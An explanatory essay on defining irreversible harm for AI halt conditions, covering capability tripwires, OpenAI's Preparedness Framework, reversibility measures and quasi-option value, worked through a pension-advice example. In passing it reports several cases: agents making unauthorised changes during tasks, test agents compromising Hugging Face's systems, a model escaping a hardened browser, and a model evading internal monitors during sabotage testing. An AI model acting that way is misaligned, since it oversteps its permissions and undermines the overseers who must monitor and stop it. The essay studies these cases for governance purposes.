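# Defining irreversible harm for AI halt conditions and tripwires

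## Halt conditions, reliance and the meanings of "irreversible"

A halt condition is a rule, set in advance, for when the operator of an AI system stops or suspends it. The observable sign that triggers the rule is a *tripwire*, such as a test score or the number of incidents in a week. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses the word more narrowly, for an AI capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. Its template is the if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and must otherwise delay deployment or development. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published frameworks of this kind by December 2024. A system already in use also needs other tripwires, because a capability test measures what a model can do, and much of the harm from a deployed system depends on what people do after reading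 its output.

Many halt conditions depend on whether harm is irreversible, because the operator has time to investigate while the system keeps running only if people can undo a mistake. Roughly, *irreversible harm* is harm after which nobody can return the people affected to an equivalent position. But people disagree about what counts as equivalent, and about how difficult or expensive the return can be before it counts as impossible.

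### Stopping and undoing

Stopping a system prevents further outputs but does nothing about the effects of earlier ones. Debates about "kill switches" tend to conflate the two problems, partly because stopping is hard enough on its own. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that stopping is an institutional practice more than a button: somebody has to settle who may stop what, on which evidence, and whose knowledge counts. The EU's AI Act requires that an overseer of a high-risk system be able to bring it to a halt "in a safe state", but leaves most of those questions open. Of the forty governance instruments Perez surveyed, seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none gives a full account of the *resumption condition*, which is what someone must show before a stopped system may run again.

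In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending with the worldwide return of Fable 5 on July 1, after it had trained a classifier to block the safeguard bypass that worried the government. The withdrawal stopped new answers but did not undo what users had already done in reliance on earlier ones. A withdrawal on that scale also has a *halting cost*, the harm caused by stopping, including harm to people who had come to depend on the system.

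Most harmful systems never get as far as a stop. Perez had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, kept 1,213 of them, and found no stop in about 80%. In cases such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring, someone usually had the practical means to intervene, and nobody had clear authority to use them. Bad advice presumably belongs with these. (The database holds incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so the 80% is no estimate for deployed systems in general.)

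### From an output to a harm

In an invented example, a pension fund runs an AI assistant that advises members whether to swap their guaranteed pension for a lump sum. Members can cancel the swap within 30 days of signing, after which it is final. One member, aged 65, has a guaranteed £12,000 a year for life, rising by 3% a year, and the fund offers her £250,000 instead. The assistant's answer leaves out the yearly rises. Ignoring interest, her total pension payments would overtake the lump sum in the seventeenth year, rather than in the twenty-first as they would without the rises.

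She believes the answer and signs. Her signing is an example of *reliance*, which means acting, or not acting, because of an AI system's output or because one expects the system to stay available. It is *detrimental reliance* if signing would leave her worse off should the output prove false or the service disappear. Other people then make decisions based on hers. She gives her son £80,000 towards a flat, he takes out a mortgage, and a seller moves house. A correction may arrive after all this, or not at all.

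How much the correction can help depends on two lengths of time. The *restoration window* is the time someone has to undo an action after taking it, here 30 days. The *detection lag* is the time between the first harmful output and the moment someone with the power to stop the system learns of it. Suppose the lag is 45 days. Every member who signed in the first two weeks will have lost the right to cancel before the fund learns of the problem. A member who signed on day 20 has five days left, in which the fund must find her, convince her that its own assistant misled her, and get a form back. To help her, the fund needs to phone her, because switching the assistant off on day 45 only protects members who would have asked it later.

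An agent, meaning an AI system with direct access to tools such as file systems and email, can do damage, such as deleting a file, without first influencing a person's beliefs or decisions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, in which 15.2% of runs included a change that the user had not authorised. The test counted these changes whether or not they caused harm. This was possible because every tool call leaves a record, along with the state before and after. The pension fund has no comparable record connecting the answer in its logs to the signature in its files, so investigators would have to infer whether one caused the other.

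The two kinds of harm also differ in how far anyone can roll them back. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's epistemic state (its context and accumulated information) from the state of the world. An operator can always roll back the epistemic state by truncating the context, but can roll back the state of the world only in part. Nobody can truncate the memory of a pensioner who has believed something for six weeks. The two kinds of harm do overlap, though. In about half of the runs with unauthorised changes, the effects were visible outside the workspace, for instance because the agent had sent an email to the wrong person, who could then read it and rely on it too.

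### Four meanings of "irreversible"

In AI safety, the meaning of "irreversible" with the longest technical history is that *the earlier state cannot be reached*. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to train agents that avoid needless damage, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. In their measure, a policy that gets from state $x$ to state $y$ in $N$ steps scores $\gamma^N$, where $\gamma \leq 1$ discounts for delay, and a policy that never arrives scores zero. The reachability $R(x;y)$ is the highest expected score that any policy can achieve. With $\gamma = 1$, this is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching $y$ from $x$. The obvious penalty is $1 - R(s_t;s')$, where $s_t$ is the current state and $s'$ is a baseline state. But any irreversible step then incurs the maximum penalty, so an agent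 loses as much for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Their *relative* reachability penalty instead averages $\max(R(s';s) - R(s_t;s), 0)$ over all states $s$, which measures how much harder each state is to reach from the current state than from the baseline. In a small grid world, agents with the plain penalty pushed a box irreversibly into a corner, while agents with the relative penalty took a longer route that avoided this. The choice of baseline also mattered. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating is irreversible.

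The pension fund has the same baseline problem, because some members would have taken the lump sum without any assistant, and their swaps are irreversible too. The mathematics is harder to apply, because Krakovna and colleagues computed reachability between all pairs of states, which they acknowledged is intractable beyond grid worlds. Turner and colleagues generalised the idea in 2019 with attainable utility, which measures how far an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of goals. More recent work on tool-using agents mostly labels or scores individual actions.

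Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes: no effect (R0), restorable (R1), compensable at a bounded cost (R2), hard to recover (R3) and irreversible (R4). For exact restoration, they require that the prior state was recorded in full, that the acting party can write it back without help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. An outsider who relies on advice has acted on the change, so harm through advice fails the third requirement by definition. They also class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. Read literally, that makes every answer to a pension member irreversible, including correct ones, so a halt condition based on it would be triggered by the first answer. They designed the scheme for tool calls, so this is not a flaw in it, but being unable to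 restore the prior state is, on its own, a poor halt trigger for advice.

Their experiments also showed that reversing an action can itself do harm. When a second person had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the saved copy erased that person's work in all eight trials. Similarly, undoing everything that followed the mother's signature would return her to where she was, but her son would lose the flat he lives in.

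A looser meaning is that *people can return to the earlier state only at excessive cost*. *Revisable by Design* defines an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if its cost is prohibitive. The *reversal cost* is the money, time and effort needed to return those affected to an equivalent position. Suppose that on day 45 an insurer would sell our member an equivalent income for £310,000. She has £170,000 left, so someone must find £140,000. A large fund could absorb that for one member, but for two thousand members the total is £280 million, which might bankrupt it. So the same signature can be reversible or irreversible depending on who pays and how many others signed. Anyone who uses this meaning in a halt condition has to set a limit on the reversal cost or leave that judgment to whoever is in charge on the day.

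On a third reading, harm is irreversible when *money cannot make up the loss*. *POLAR* (2026) scores this for agents by giving each possible reversing action a number between 0 and 1. An exact inverse keeps its full weight, a compensating action loses a share for whatever it fails to restore, and an action that irreversibly consumes something scores zero. The pension loss looks mild on this reading if the fund repays the member soon. But if nobody corrects the error for years and she goes back to work at 70 because her lump sum is running out, a payment at 73 would replace the income but could not give back the three years she spent working.

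The remaining meaning is that *no remedy is feasible in the time available*. *POLAR* has a category for actions that people can reverse only while some bound holds. Such an action keeps its full score inside the bound and scores zero outside it. A 30-day cancellation right works this way, but the real window can be shorter than the legal one. Our member signed on day 3, so she could legally cancel until day 33. To cancel she must hand back £250,000, and on day 15 she gave £80,000 of it to her son, so her real restoration window was 12 days. This is the only one of the four meanings on which the speed of detection decides whether a harm counts as irreversible. That makes it attractive for a halt condition but also awkward, because when a careless operator detects nothing, more and more of the harm becomes irreversible.

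### The UN test: irremediable character

Human rights policy has a test that combines several of these meanings. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), which set out the conduct expected of all companies, a company judges the severity of its impacts by their "scale, scope and irremediable character" (commentary to Principle 14). The UN Human Rights Office's Interpretive Guide (2012) explains scale as gravity, scope as the number of people affected, and irremediability as any limits on the ability to restore those people to a situation "at least the same as, or equivalent to" the one before. Financial compensation counts only to the extent that it can bring about that restoration. A payment to the pensioner would therefore count if it bought her an equivalent income, but not if it were a goodwill payment that left her short.

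This wording accepts an equivalent position in place of the original one, which avoids the problem with strict reachability. It sets no limit on cost. Principle 24 takes timing into account. Under it, a company that cannot deal with everything at once starts with the most severe impacts, or those that a delayed response would make irremediable. Principle 19 is relevant to the harm a halt can cause, since it requires a company considering ending a business relationship because of abuses to take into account the harm that ending it might do. The UN Human Rights B-Tech Project has since applied the Guiding Principles to generative AI, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported in *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*.

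The test is incomplete as a halt condition because it was designed for setting priorities. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's glossary entry *Severe Human Rights Impact* treats any one of the three characteristics as enough to make an impact severe, and describes irremediability as a matter of how easily people could regain their prior enjoyment of a right. The commentary to Principle 24 likewise treats severity as relative to the other impacts the company has found. A company can rank ten problems on that basis without deciding how irremediable a harm must be before it switches something off, but a halt condition needs that threshold.

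### Where the disagreements lie

There are five main positions on which harms should trigger a halt. One ties halts to capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI's framework for severe risks includes "irremediable" among its criteria. Another comes from environmental economics and values a halt because it protects the chance to learn. Economists call the gain from being able to use later information *quasi-option value*, and people lose it if they take an irreversible step first. Under a third position, modelled on the legal doctrine of reliance, a harm to individuals is irreversible when they relied on the system and cannot resume their former position. Others would judge irreversibility across a whole population, where small effects can add up to something nobody can reverse. Some critics think irreversibility is the wrong trigger, because a change can be permanent but trivial,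 or temporary but terrible.

Three disputed questions bear on the choice between them. Do the effects of relying on an AI system last after the system stops, or do people mostly recover? How does a halt affect the people who depend on the system? Does a definition keep its meaning once stopping causes losses? The last question raises the risk of *definitional drift*, a gradual change in what people take a halt condition to mean, whether or not its wording changes. For example, a fund that loses money every day its assistant is off has a reason to decide that a swap signed 31 days ago still counts as reversible.

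## The view that halts should follow catastrophic capability thresholds

AI developers' published frameworks mostly consist of if-then commitments, which tie halts to a model's capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Nobody has to decide whether a harm is reversible, because the halt is supposed to come before any harm occurs.

### The case for testing capabilities

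The biggest advantage of capability thresholds is that they can trigger a halt before any harm occurs. A developer that tests before release can find a dangerous ability while the model is still inside the company. In the pension example, by contrast, the fund learned of the error 45 days after the first bad answer, when some members had already lost their right to cancel. Early detection matters most for harms like an engineered pandemic, where a correction afterwards would help little.

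Such a rule should also produce few false alarms, because it covers only a handful of extreme abilities. Halting delays a model's benefits along with its risks, so Karnofsky argues that a tripwire is worth having only if the safeguards it triggers would prevent more damage than they cause. He looked for abilities with a nontrivial likelihood of causing a catastrophe that costs society over $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of causing one that costs over $10 billion. He kept six candidates, two on chemical and biological weapons, two on cyber operations, one on the automation of AI research, and one on persuasion.

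His damage estimates allow for people's ability to respond. AI that is very good at fraud, for instance, might not qualify, because early cases could prompt banks to invest in better detection before the total damage grew too large. Reversibility matters here only indirectly, through whether society can adapt after the first cases, even if the first victims never get their money back.

Halting at capability thresholds also requires tests that developers can run. Karnofsky proposes pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that a developer could in principle carry out. One example is having the model guide an amateur through a safe task that is as difficult as making a chemical weapon. Such a test would be slow and costly, but it gives developers a target for designing cheaper ones. If any model that could pass the limit eval could also pass some cheaper test, then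 failing the cheaper test is evidence that a model lacks the dangerous ability. Passing it shows much less, so cheap tests are useful for clearing weak models but become less useful as models improve. A model that passes the limit eval might still be harmless in practice, but Karnofsky would accept some false alarms and have developers treat it as dangerous, since they would have no practical way left to find out.

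### How OpenAI's thresholds work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which updates the first version from December 2023, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set the threshold this high to focus on the worst risks, and it handles lesser harms through other policies.

OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

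1. *Plausible*: there is an identifiable causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe*: a plausible threat model leads to harm on the scale just described.
4. *Net new*: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

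The second half of the last criterion is close to defining a harm as irreversible when no remedy is feasible in the time available. But OpenAI sets no limit on the time or cost of reversal, so which harms meet the criterion depends largely on how readers interpret "feasible".

The "or" in the fifth criterion is just as important, because it means a harm can qualify without being irreversible. A cyberattack that shut down a country's payment systems for a month could meet the criterion because people would feel it at once, even if engineers later restored every account. A slow harm can also meet it if there is no feasible remedy. The criterion rules out only harms that are both slow and repairable, presumably because there would be time to deal with them after they began. An irreversible harm can still fail to qualify for other reasons, such as affecting only a few hundred people.

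Three categories meet all five criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI describes the last as "potentially irremediable" because rapid acceleration in AI capabilities might be hard to track and have severe, hard-to-predict consequences.

Each category has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. At "Critical", it needs them during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In biology, a model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full engineering cycle for a biological threat without human intervention. In cybersecurity, it is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. The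 response OpenAI prescribes for all three categories is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

One of these thresholds loses some of the timing advantage because one of its indicators appears only after months of acceleration. OpenAI counts a model as Critical for self-improvement if it causes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a superhuman AI research agent.

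Whether a model has crossed a threshold is also partly a matter of judgment. OpenAI first runs automated tests with cut-off scores it sets beforehand. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for deeper expert testing and uses "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. The group then recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The condition for resuming is that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards mostly leave out how much assurance the safeguards must provide, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

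The bigger gap for a system already in use is that this halt applies to development. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that a released model's safeguards are not working, it commits to checking the evidence and reviewing whether the safeguards are sufficient, but it gives no equivalent rule for withdrawing the model.

### The first model to cross a Critical threshold

OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had placed the preceding GPT-5.6 models at High. In expert testing, Astra used previously unknown flaws to break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the host computer. By September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.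 It released Astra broadly two days later, with stronger safeguards and with the most advanced cyber capabilities limited to a smaller group.

The tests picked up the ability before release and the alarm was correct, which is good evidence for part of the case. The alarm was the first Critical designation since the framework began almost three years earlier, which fits the claim that false alarms are few. But one alarm is not enough to estimate a false alarm rate, and it doesn't show whether the tests missed other dangerous abilities.

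The halt was partial. On August 7, OpenAI paused only those internal activities with Astra that fell short of its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks for the latest models intended for deployment. It also put its largest planned run on hold and restarted it on August 28. Smaller-scale training continued in the meantime. The framework's wording arguably allows this, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and it specified them within weeks.

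A capability test was not the only trigger, either. OpenAI dates the two-week pause from an earlier incident, in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had never designated any other model Critical. So a tripwire based on what systems had actually done accounted for part of the stop, and the harm that set it off came from a system that no Critical threshold had caught. (The harm was far below OpenAI's definition of severe.)

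The resumption condition also did not require OpenAI to remove every serious doubt. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reported that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor and more resistant to misuse, but that it could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage.

OpenAI has since begun to revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023. By early December 2026, OpenAI had apparently not published a third version, so the April 2025 wording remained in place.

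### Lower figures and other wording

OpenAI has a second set of figures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least 200 billion, the new figures are lower by a factor of 40 or more for people and 200 or more for money. (The comparison for people is rough, because the older figure includes grave injuries.)

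The lower figures do not replace the higher ones. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document's definition of risk has no equivalent of the Framework's "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm when deciding whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, so a billion-dollar loss that an insurer repays within a month counts the same as one that nobody ever repays.

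The figures follow California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm from a single incident. The definition does not depend on whether the harm is repairable.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act, gives reversibility a somewhat larger role. Under an appendix, a risk can be systemic partly because it is difficult or impossible to reverse. That affects which risks a developer must look for, but does not by itself require a stop. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires a developer to assess its model before putting it on the market. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It must also monitor the model after release and take serious incidents into account. The chapter recommends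 considering how fast people are adopting AI models when identifying risks. A capability test doesn't measure adoption, although a mistaken belief is a much bigger problem when a hundred million people are asking the same model.

The thresholds that Karnofsky quoted from Google's and Anthropic's frameworks in 2024 mainly concerned how much danger a model added. Google's biological threshold concerned how far a model helps a non-expert cause severe harm "compared to other means". Anthropic measured the increase in risk against what people could already learn from search engines and textbooks. Neither passage included a condition about reversibility. That omission is understandable for weapons, because hardly anyone would argue that mass deaths are reversible, but it leaves little guidance about harms whose reversibility people dispute.

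### Harms that spread through belief and habit

The main objection to the capability view is that it leaves out harms that work through people's beliefs and habits. These harms can develop without a clear starting point, as when a person gradually stops checking an assistant's answers or a public slowly comes to believe something false. A cyberattack, by contrast, has a beginning, and someone can usually describe the capability that made it possible.

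OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion and set the Critical threshold at content persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead restrict the use of its models for political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service, and would watch for violations after release.

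In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says that the framework covers risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but does not specify which criteria they fail. The fifth criterion does not obviously exclude them, because a slow harm qualifies if there is no feasible remedy. They seem more likely to fail on severity and measurability, since it is hard to show that a persuasive model would cause thousands of deaths, or to test for that risk.

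The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility, and he pointed to the old Critical threshold to show what kind of ability was at stake. The same version of the framework introduced "Research Categories" for capabilities that do not yet meet the criteria but deserve further work. OpenAI could instead have moved persuasion there, as it did with nuclear and radiological risks.

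The capability view can include persuasion. Karnofsky proposes a tripwire for the ability to make professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective, measured, for example, by the number of people who change their vote per dollar spent. A developer could at least try to estimate this before release. But the tripwire is designed for deliberate persuasion campaigns, so it would miss an assistant that misleads people by accident.

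The topic returned in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which lists "harmful manipulation" alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The framework defines this as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. It sets out three tiers of capability, with examples, for each of the other categories, although most of the loss-of-control tiers are still exploratory. For manipulation, OpenAI says only that its approach is exploratory and may change substantially. Manipulation cannot yet serve as a halt condition because it has no threshold.

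OpenAI replies that monitoring after release suits these harms better than testing a model beforehand. It also thinks that many of them need solutions across society, such as technical standards and laws for showing where content came from. This view has merit, because the effect of a message depends on who sees it, how often, and what their friends think of it, and a test of the model alone measures little of that. Persuasive ability is also hard to separate from ordinary usefulness. A model that can explain a vaccine's benefits clearly can probably write a misleading leaflet too, so a developer that halted every persuasive model would have to halt nearly all of them.

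But relying on monitoring gives up the timing advantage that made capability thresholds attractive. The detection lag matters again, and it may be long. OpenAI's monitoring of its own models in training and testing shows how short the lag can be under good conditions. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors picking up concerning activity. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It is possible because the monitors have access to the model's available reasoning and every tool it uses. They cannot detect what people do offline, such as a pensioner signing a form at home. Monitoring for misuse would also miss a pension fund member who asks an honest question, because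 it is designed to detect users who break the rules.

### Could the pension example trip a threshold?

OpenAI's five criteria give a mixed result for the fund's assistant. Its answers could plausibly lead to a loss, although not a severe one. The error is easy to measure, because a tester could ask the assistant a few hundred pension questions and count how often it leaves out the yearly rises. It is debatable whether the harm is net new, because a careless human adviser could have made the same mistake in 2021, but not so cheaply or for so many people at once. The harm is not instantaneous, but it may well be irremediable once members can no longer cancel, if the fund cannot afford to restore their pensions.

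So severity, not the irreversibility criterion, keeps the example out. An equivalent income costs £310,000 and the member received £250,000, so she lost about £60,000 by swapping. Restoring her pension would take more, £140,000, because she has given £80,000 to her son. If two thousand members lose £60,000 each, the total is £120 million, or $156 million at an assumed rate of $1.30 to the pound. It would take about 12,800 members to reach the $1 billion in the newer framework, and about 2.6 million to reach $200 billion.

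The smaller number is plausible, since one company might sell the same assistant to dozens of funds. A faulty update that misled 12,800 members could then count as a single incident, or as 12,800 separate swaps that each fall far below the threshold. It would also be strange to leave the assistant running on the argument that the economic damage is close to zero because the funds save whatever their members lose.

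Even harm to 2.6 million members would not trip a capability threshold, because the thresholds measure what a model can do. The assistant caused harm by leaving something out, which a more capable model would probably do less often, so a rule that stops models for being too capable is more likely to stop the better adviser. A fully developed manipulation tier would not help either, because the assistant was not pursuing any strategy. The EU Code's safety chapter applies to the providers of the underlying models, so the fund has no duties under it.

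The developer or the fund could use the same method in reverse, by setting a minimum level of competence. For example, the fund might refuse to launch the assistant if it omits the yearly rises in more than one answer in a thousand. The fund could then still act before anyone is harmed. However, someone would have to choose which errors to test for and how strict to be about each, and reversibility can help with those choices. It makes sense to tolerate far fewer errors about swaps, which can cost a member £60,000 after 30 days, than errors about the fund's opening hours, which lead to a wasted trip.

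## The view that a halt should protect the chance to learn

A capability threshold only helps with dangers that somebody has thought to test for. The pension fund had no test for missing yearly rises because nobody there expected the assistant to leave them out. Since the 1970s, environmental economists have studied a similar problem, how to decide on a step that nobody can undo when its consequences will only become clear later. They conclude that waiting has a value of its own, provided people can use what they learn in the meantime. On this view, a halt is meant to get information while it is still useful, and a harm is irreversible to the extent that it removes a choice people would want back once they knew more.

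### Quasi-option value

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered an area of wilderness that someone could develop but never restore. The benefits of preserving it were uncertain, and people would learn more about them over time. A standard cost-benefit analysis compares developing the land now with never developing it. This biases the analysis towards development because it leaves out the option of preserving the land for now and deciding later with better information. Claude Henry published a related argument that year, and Michael Hanemann developed the idea further in 1989. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that the argument applies even to someone who is not averse to risk and cares only about the average outcome.

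Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out the definition in a model with two periods. The decision-maker can act in the first period, which settles the matter for good, or wait and choose again in the second. Let $V^l(0)$ be the expected value of waiting if the decision-maker will know the truth by the second period, and $V^p(0)$ the expected value of waiting if they will know no more than they do now. The quasi-option value is

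$$QOV = V^l(0) - V^p(0),$$

the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it. It is never negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore what they learn.

Finance has a similar concept, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought to a wide audience in 1994. Their option value compares the best choice when one can wait and learn with the best choice when it is now or never:

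$$OV = \max(A, W) - \max(A, N).$$

Here $A$ is the expected value of acting now, $W$ that of waiting with learning, and $N$ that of never acting. If this number is positive, acting now is a mistake. A positive quasi-option value isn't enough to show this, because the decision-maker may give up more by waiting than the learning is worth. The terms are easy to mix up. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses that name for the amount by which waiting beats the best immediate commitment, which is closer to Dixit and Pindyck's concept.

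### A worked example

Suppose the pension fund is deciding whether to open its assistant to all members and cannot reverse the decision. Opening it saves £10 million straight away. There is a 0.7 probability that the assistant is sound, in which case the fund and its members gain another £40 million later. If it has a serious flaw, it misleads 1,000 members into swaps that cost them £60,000 each, a total loss of £60 million.

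In millions of pounds, deploying now is worth $10 + 0.7 \times 40 - 0.3 \times 60 = 20$. If the fund waits, it gives up the first 10. If it learns nothing while waiting, it faces the same gamble, which is worth $28 - 18 = 10$. If it learns the truth, it deploys the assistant only if it is sound, so waiting is worth $0.7 \times 40 = 28$.

| £ million | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|
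| Deploy now | 20 | 20 |
| Wait | 10 | 28 |

The quasi-option value is $28 - 10 = 18$, and the chance to learn changes the fund's best choice from deploying now to waiting. The 18 is also the expected loss from a flawed assistant ($0.3 \times 60$), which the fund avoids by finding out whether the assistant is flawed before deploying it.

Traeger explains that one must add the 18 to what the chance to act later is worth without any learning, here 10, before comparing the total with the 20 from deploying. The total, 28, exceeds 20 by 8, which is Dixit and Pindyck's option value. If waiting has a further cost of more than £8 million, perhaps because members go without advice, deploying is again the better choice.

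The result also depends on the probability of a flaw. With these payoffs, waiting is better only if that probability is above one in six. A fund that lowers its estimate from 30% to 15% no longer has a reason to wait, whether it did so because of evidence or impatience. Waiting must also have a good chance of settling the question. If the fund learns the truth with probability $q$ and otherwise deploys without knowing it, waiting is worth $10 + 18q$, which exceeds 20 only if $q$ is above about 56%.

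### Irreversibility as a matter of degree

Now suppose the fund can reverse the decision. If a flaw is found after deployment, the fund can pay £$k$ million to get everyone out of their swaps and avoid the £60 million loss. Deploying now is then worth $10 + 28 - 0.3k$, which is more than 28 whenever $k$ is below about 33, or roughly £33,000 for each of the 1,000 members.

Cancelling a swap within 30 days takes the fund a phone call and some paperwork, which is far below that limit. After 30 days, it costs at least £60,000 per member. So with the same assistant, the fund should deploy now if it would discover a flaw within those 30 days, and wait if it would discover it later.

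If irreversible harm is defined as harm that is excessively costly to undo, somebody has to decide what counts as excessive. This approach partly solves that problem, because the limit follows from the other numbers. But those numbers are mostly guesses, and the calculation sets one person's gain against another's loss. A member who has lost £60,000 gets nothing from the £40 million that other people might have gained.

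Estimates of quasi-option value are scarce even in environmental economics. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest. But the effect mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forest is worth to people in other countries. A survey of 158 people about water quality in an Iowa lake produced a much larger estimate. They valued being able to wait a year and learn more at over 75% of what they would pay for the improvements. Someone setting a halt condition for an AI system has less information to work with than either group of researchers had.

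### Halting a system that is already running

The theory is about whether to take a step, whereas a halt condition is about whether to stop something that has begun. It is too late for the fund to choose whether to launch. But each new swap is a separate irreversible step, so the same reasoning applies to members who have not signed yet.

Suppose a member complains, and the fund thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant is leaving out the yearly rises. If it is, it misleads 20 members a day into signing. An audit will settle the matter in 40 days. If the assistant stays on, everyone who signs in the first ten days will lose the right to cancel before the audit ends. That is 200 members and £12 million, or an expected loss of £2.4 million. Halting is worthwhile if it costs less than that. If the audit takes 20 days, every member who signs during it can still cancel when the result arrives,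 and the reason for halting mostly disappears. (Some members will have given the money away by then, so the fund should allow a margin.)

This suggests a fairly simple halt condition, that an AI should stop when finding out would take longer than people have to undo what they are doing. It also suggests alternatives to stopping. For example, the fund could extend the cancellation period to 60 days while the audit runs, which would protect the same choice and keep the assistant available. The extension would also help members who signed before the complaint, because their 30 days keep running during a halt.

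By the same reasoning, the operator should restart the system once it has learned what it stopped to learn, or once the losses from waiting longer would outweigh the value of what it is likely to learn. Graham-Tomasi shows that information has no quasi-option value if all the possible news is good, or all of it bad, because the information cannot change the decision. So before a halt, an operator should be able to name one finding that would lead it to resume and another that would lead it to withdraw the system. If the operator would switch the assistant back on whatever the audit found, halting during the audit only protects the members who would have signed in that time.

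### When the argument for waiting fails

Sometimes people can learn only by going ahead, a point Graham-Tomasi credits to Miller and Lad (1984). An oil company cannot find out how much oil lies under a wilderness without developing some of it. In the pension example, if only deployment can reveal the flaw, waiting is worth 10 and deploying now is worth 20.

Much of the argument can still hold if the fund runs a small trial. Suppose the fund opens the assistant to 10% of its members, and the trial is certain to reveal any flaw. The fund gains £1 million straight away and an expected £28 million from a sound assistant, less an expected loss of £1.8 million among the trial members. The total is £27.2 million, nearly as much as learning without exposing anyone. But a trial that misses the flaw gives the fund false confidence. If the fund expands after every trial that finds nothing, a trial of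 any size is better than full deployment only if its chance of catching the flaw is above the same 56%.

Whether learning requires exposure depends on the kind of flaw. A tester who reads the assistant's answers before any member sees them can notice that they leave out yearly rises. But reading the answers wouldn't show whether members stop getting second opinions after a year of using the assistant.

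Waiting can also do irreversible harm. In the OECD chapter's example of climate policy, spending on emission cuts may be unrecoverable, which is a reason to wait for better science, but warming is irreversible too, which is a reason to act. Charles Kolstad (1996) analysed this conflict for greenhouse gases and found that which reason is stronger depends on the details. A halt involves the same conflict. A member who has to choose during the halt may sign a bad swap that a sound assistant would have talked her out of. In the example, if the wait permanently destroys more than about 29% of the later benefit, the fund should deploy now. Calling one option "irreversible" therefore doesn't show which to choose. Cass Sunstein has made a broader criticism of precaution along these lines.

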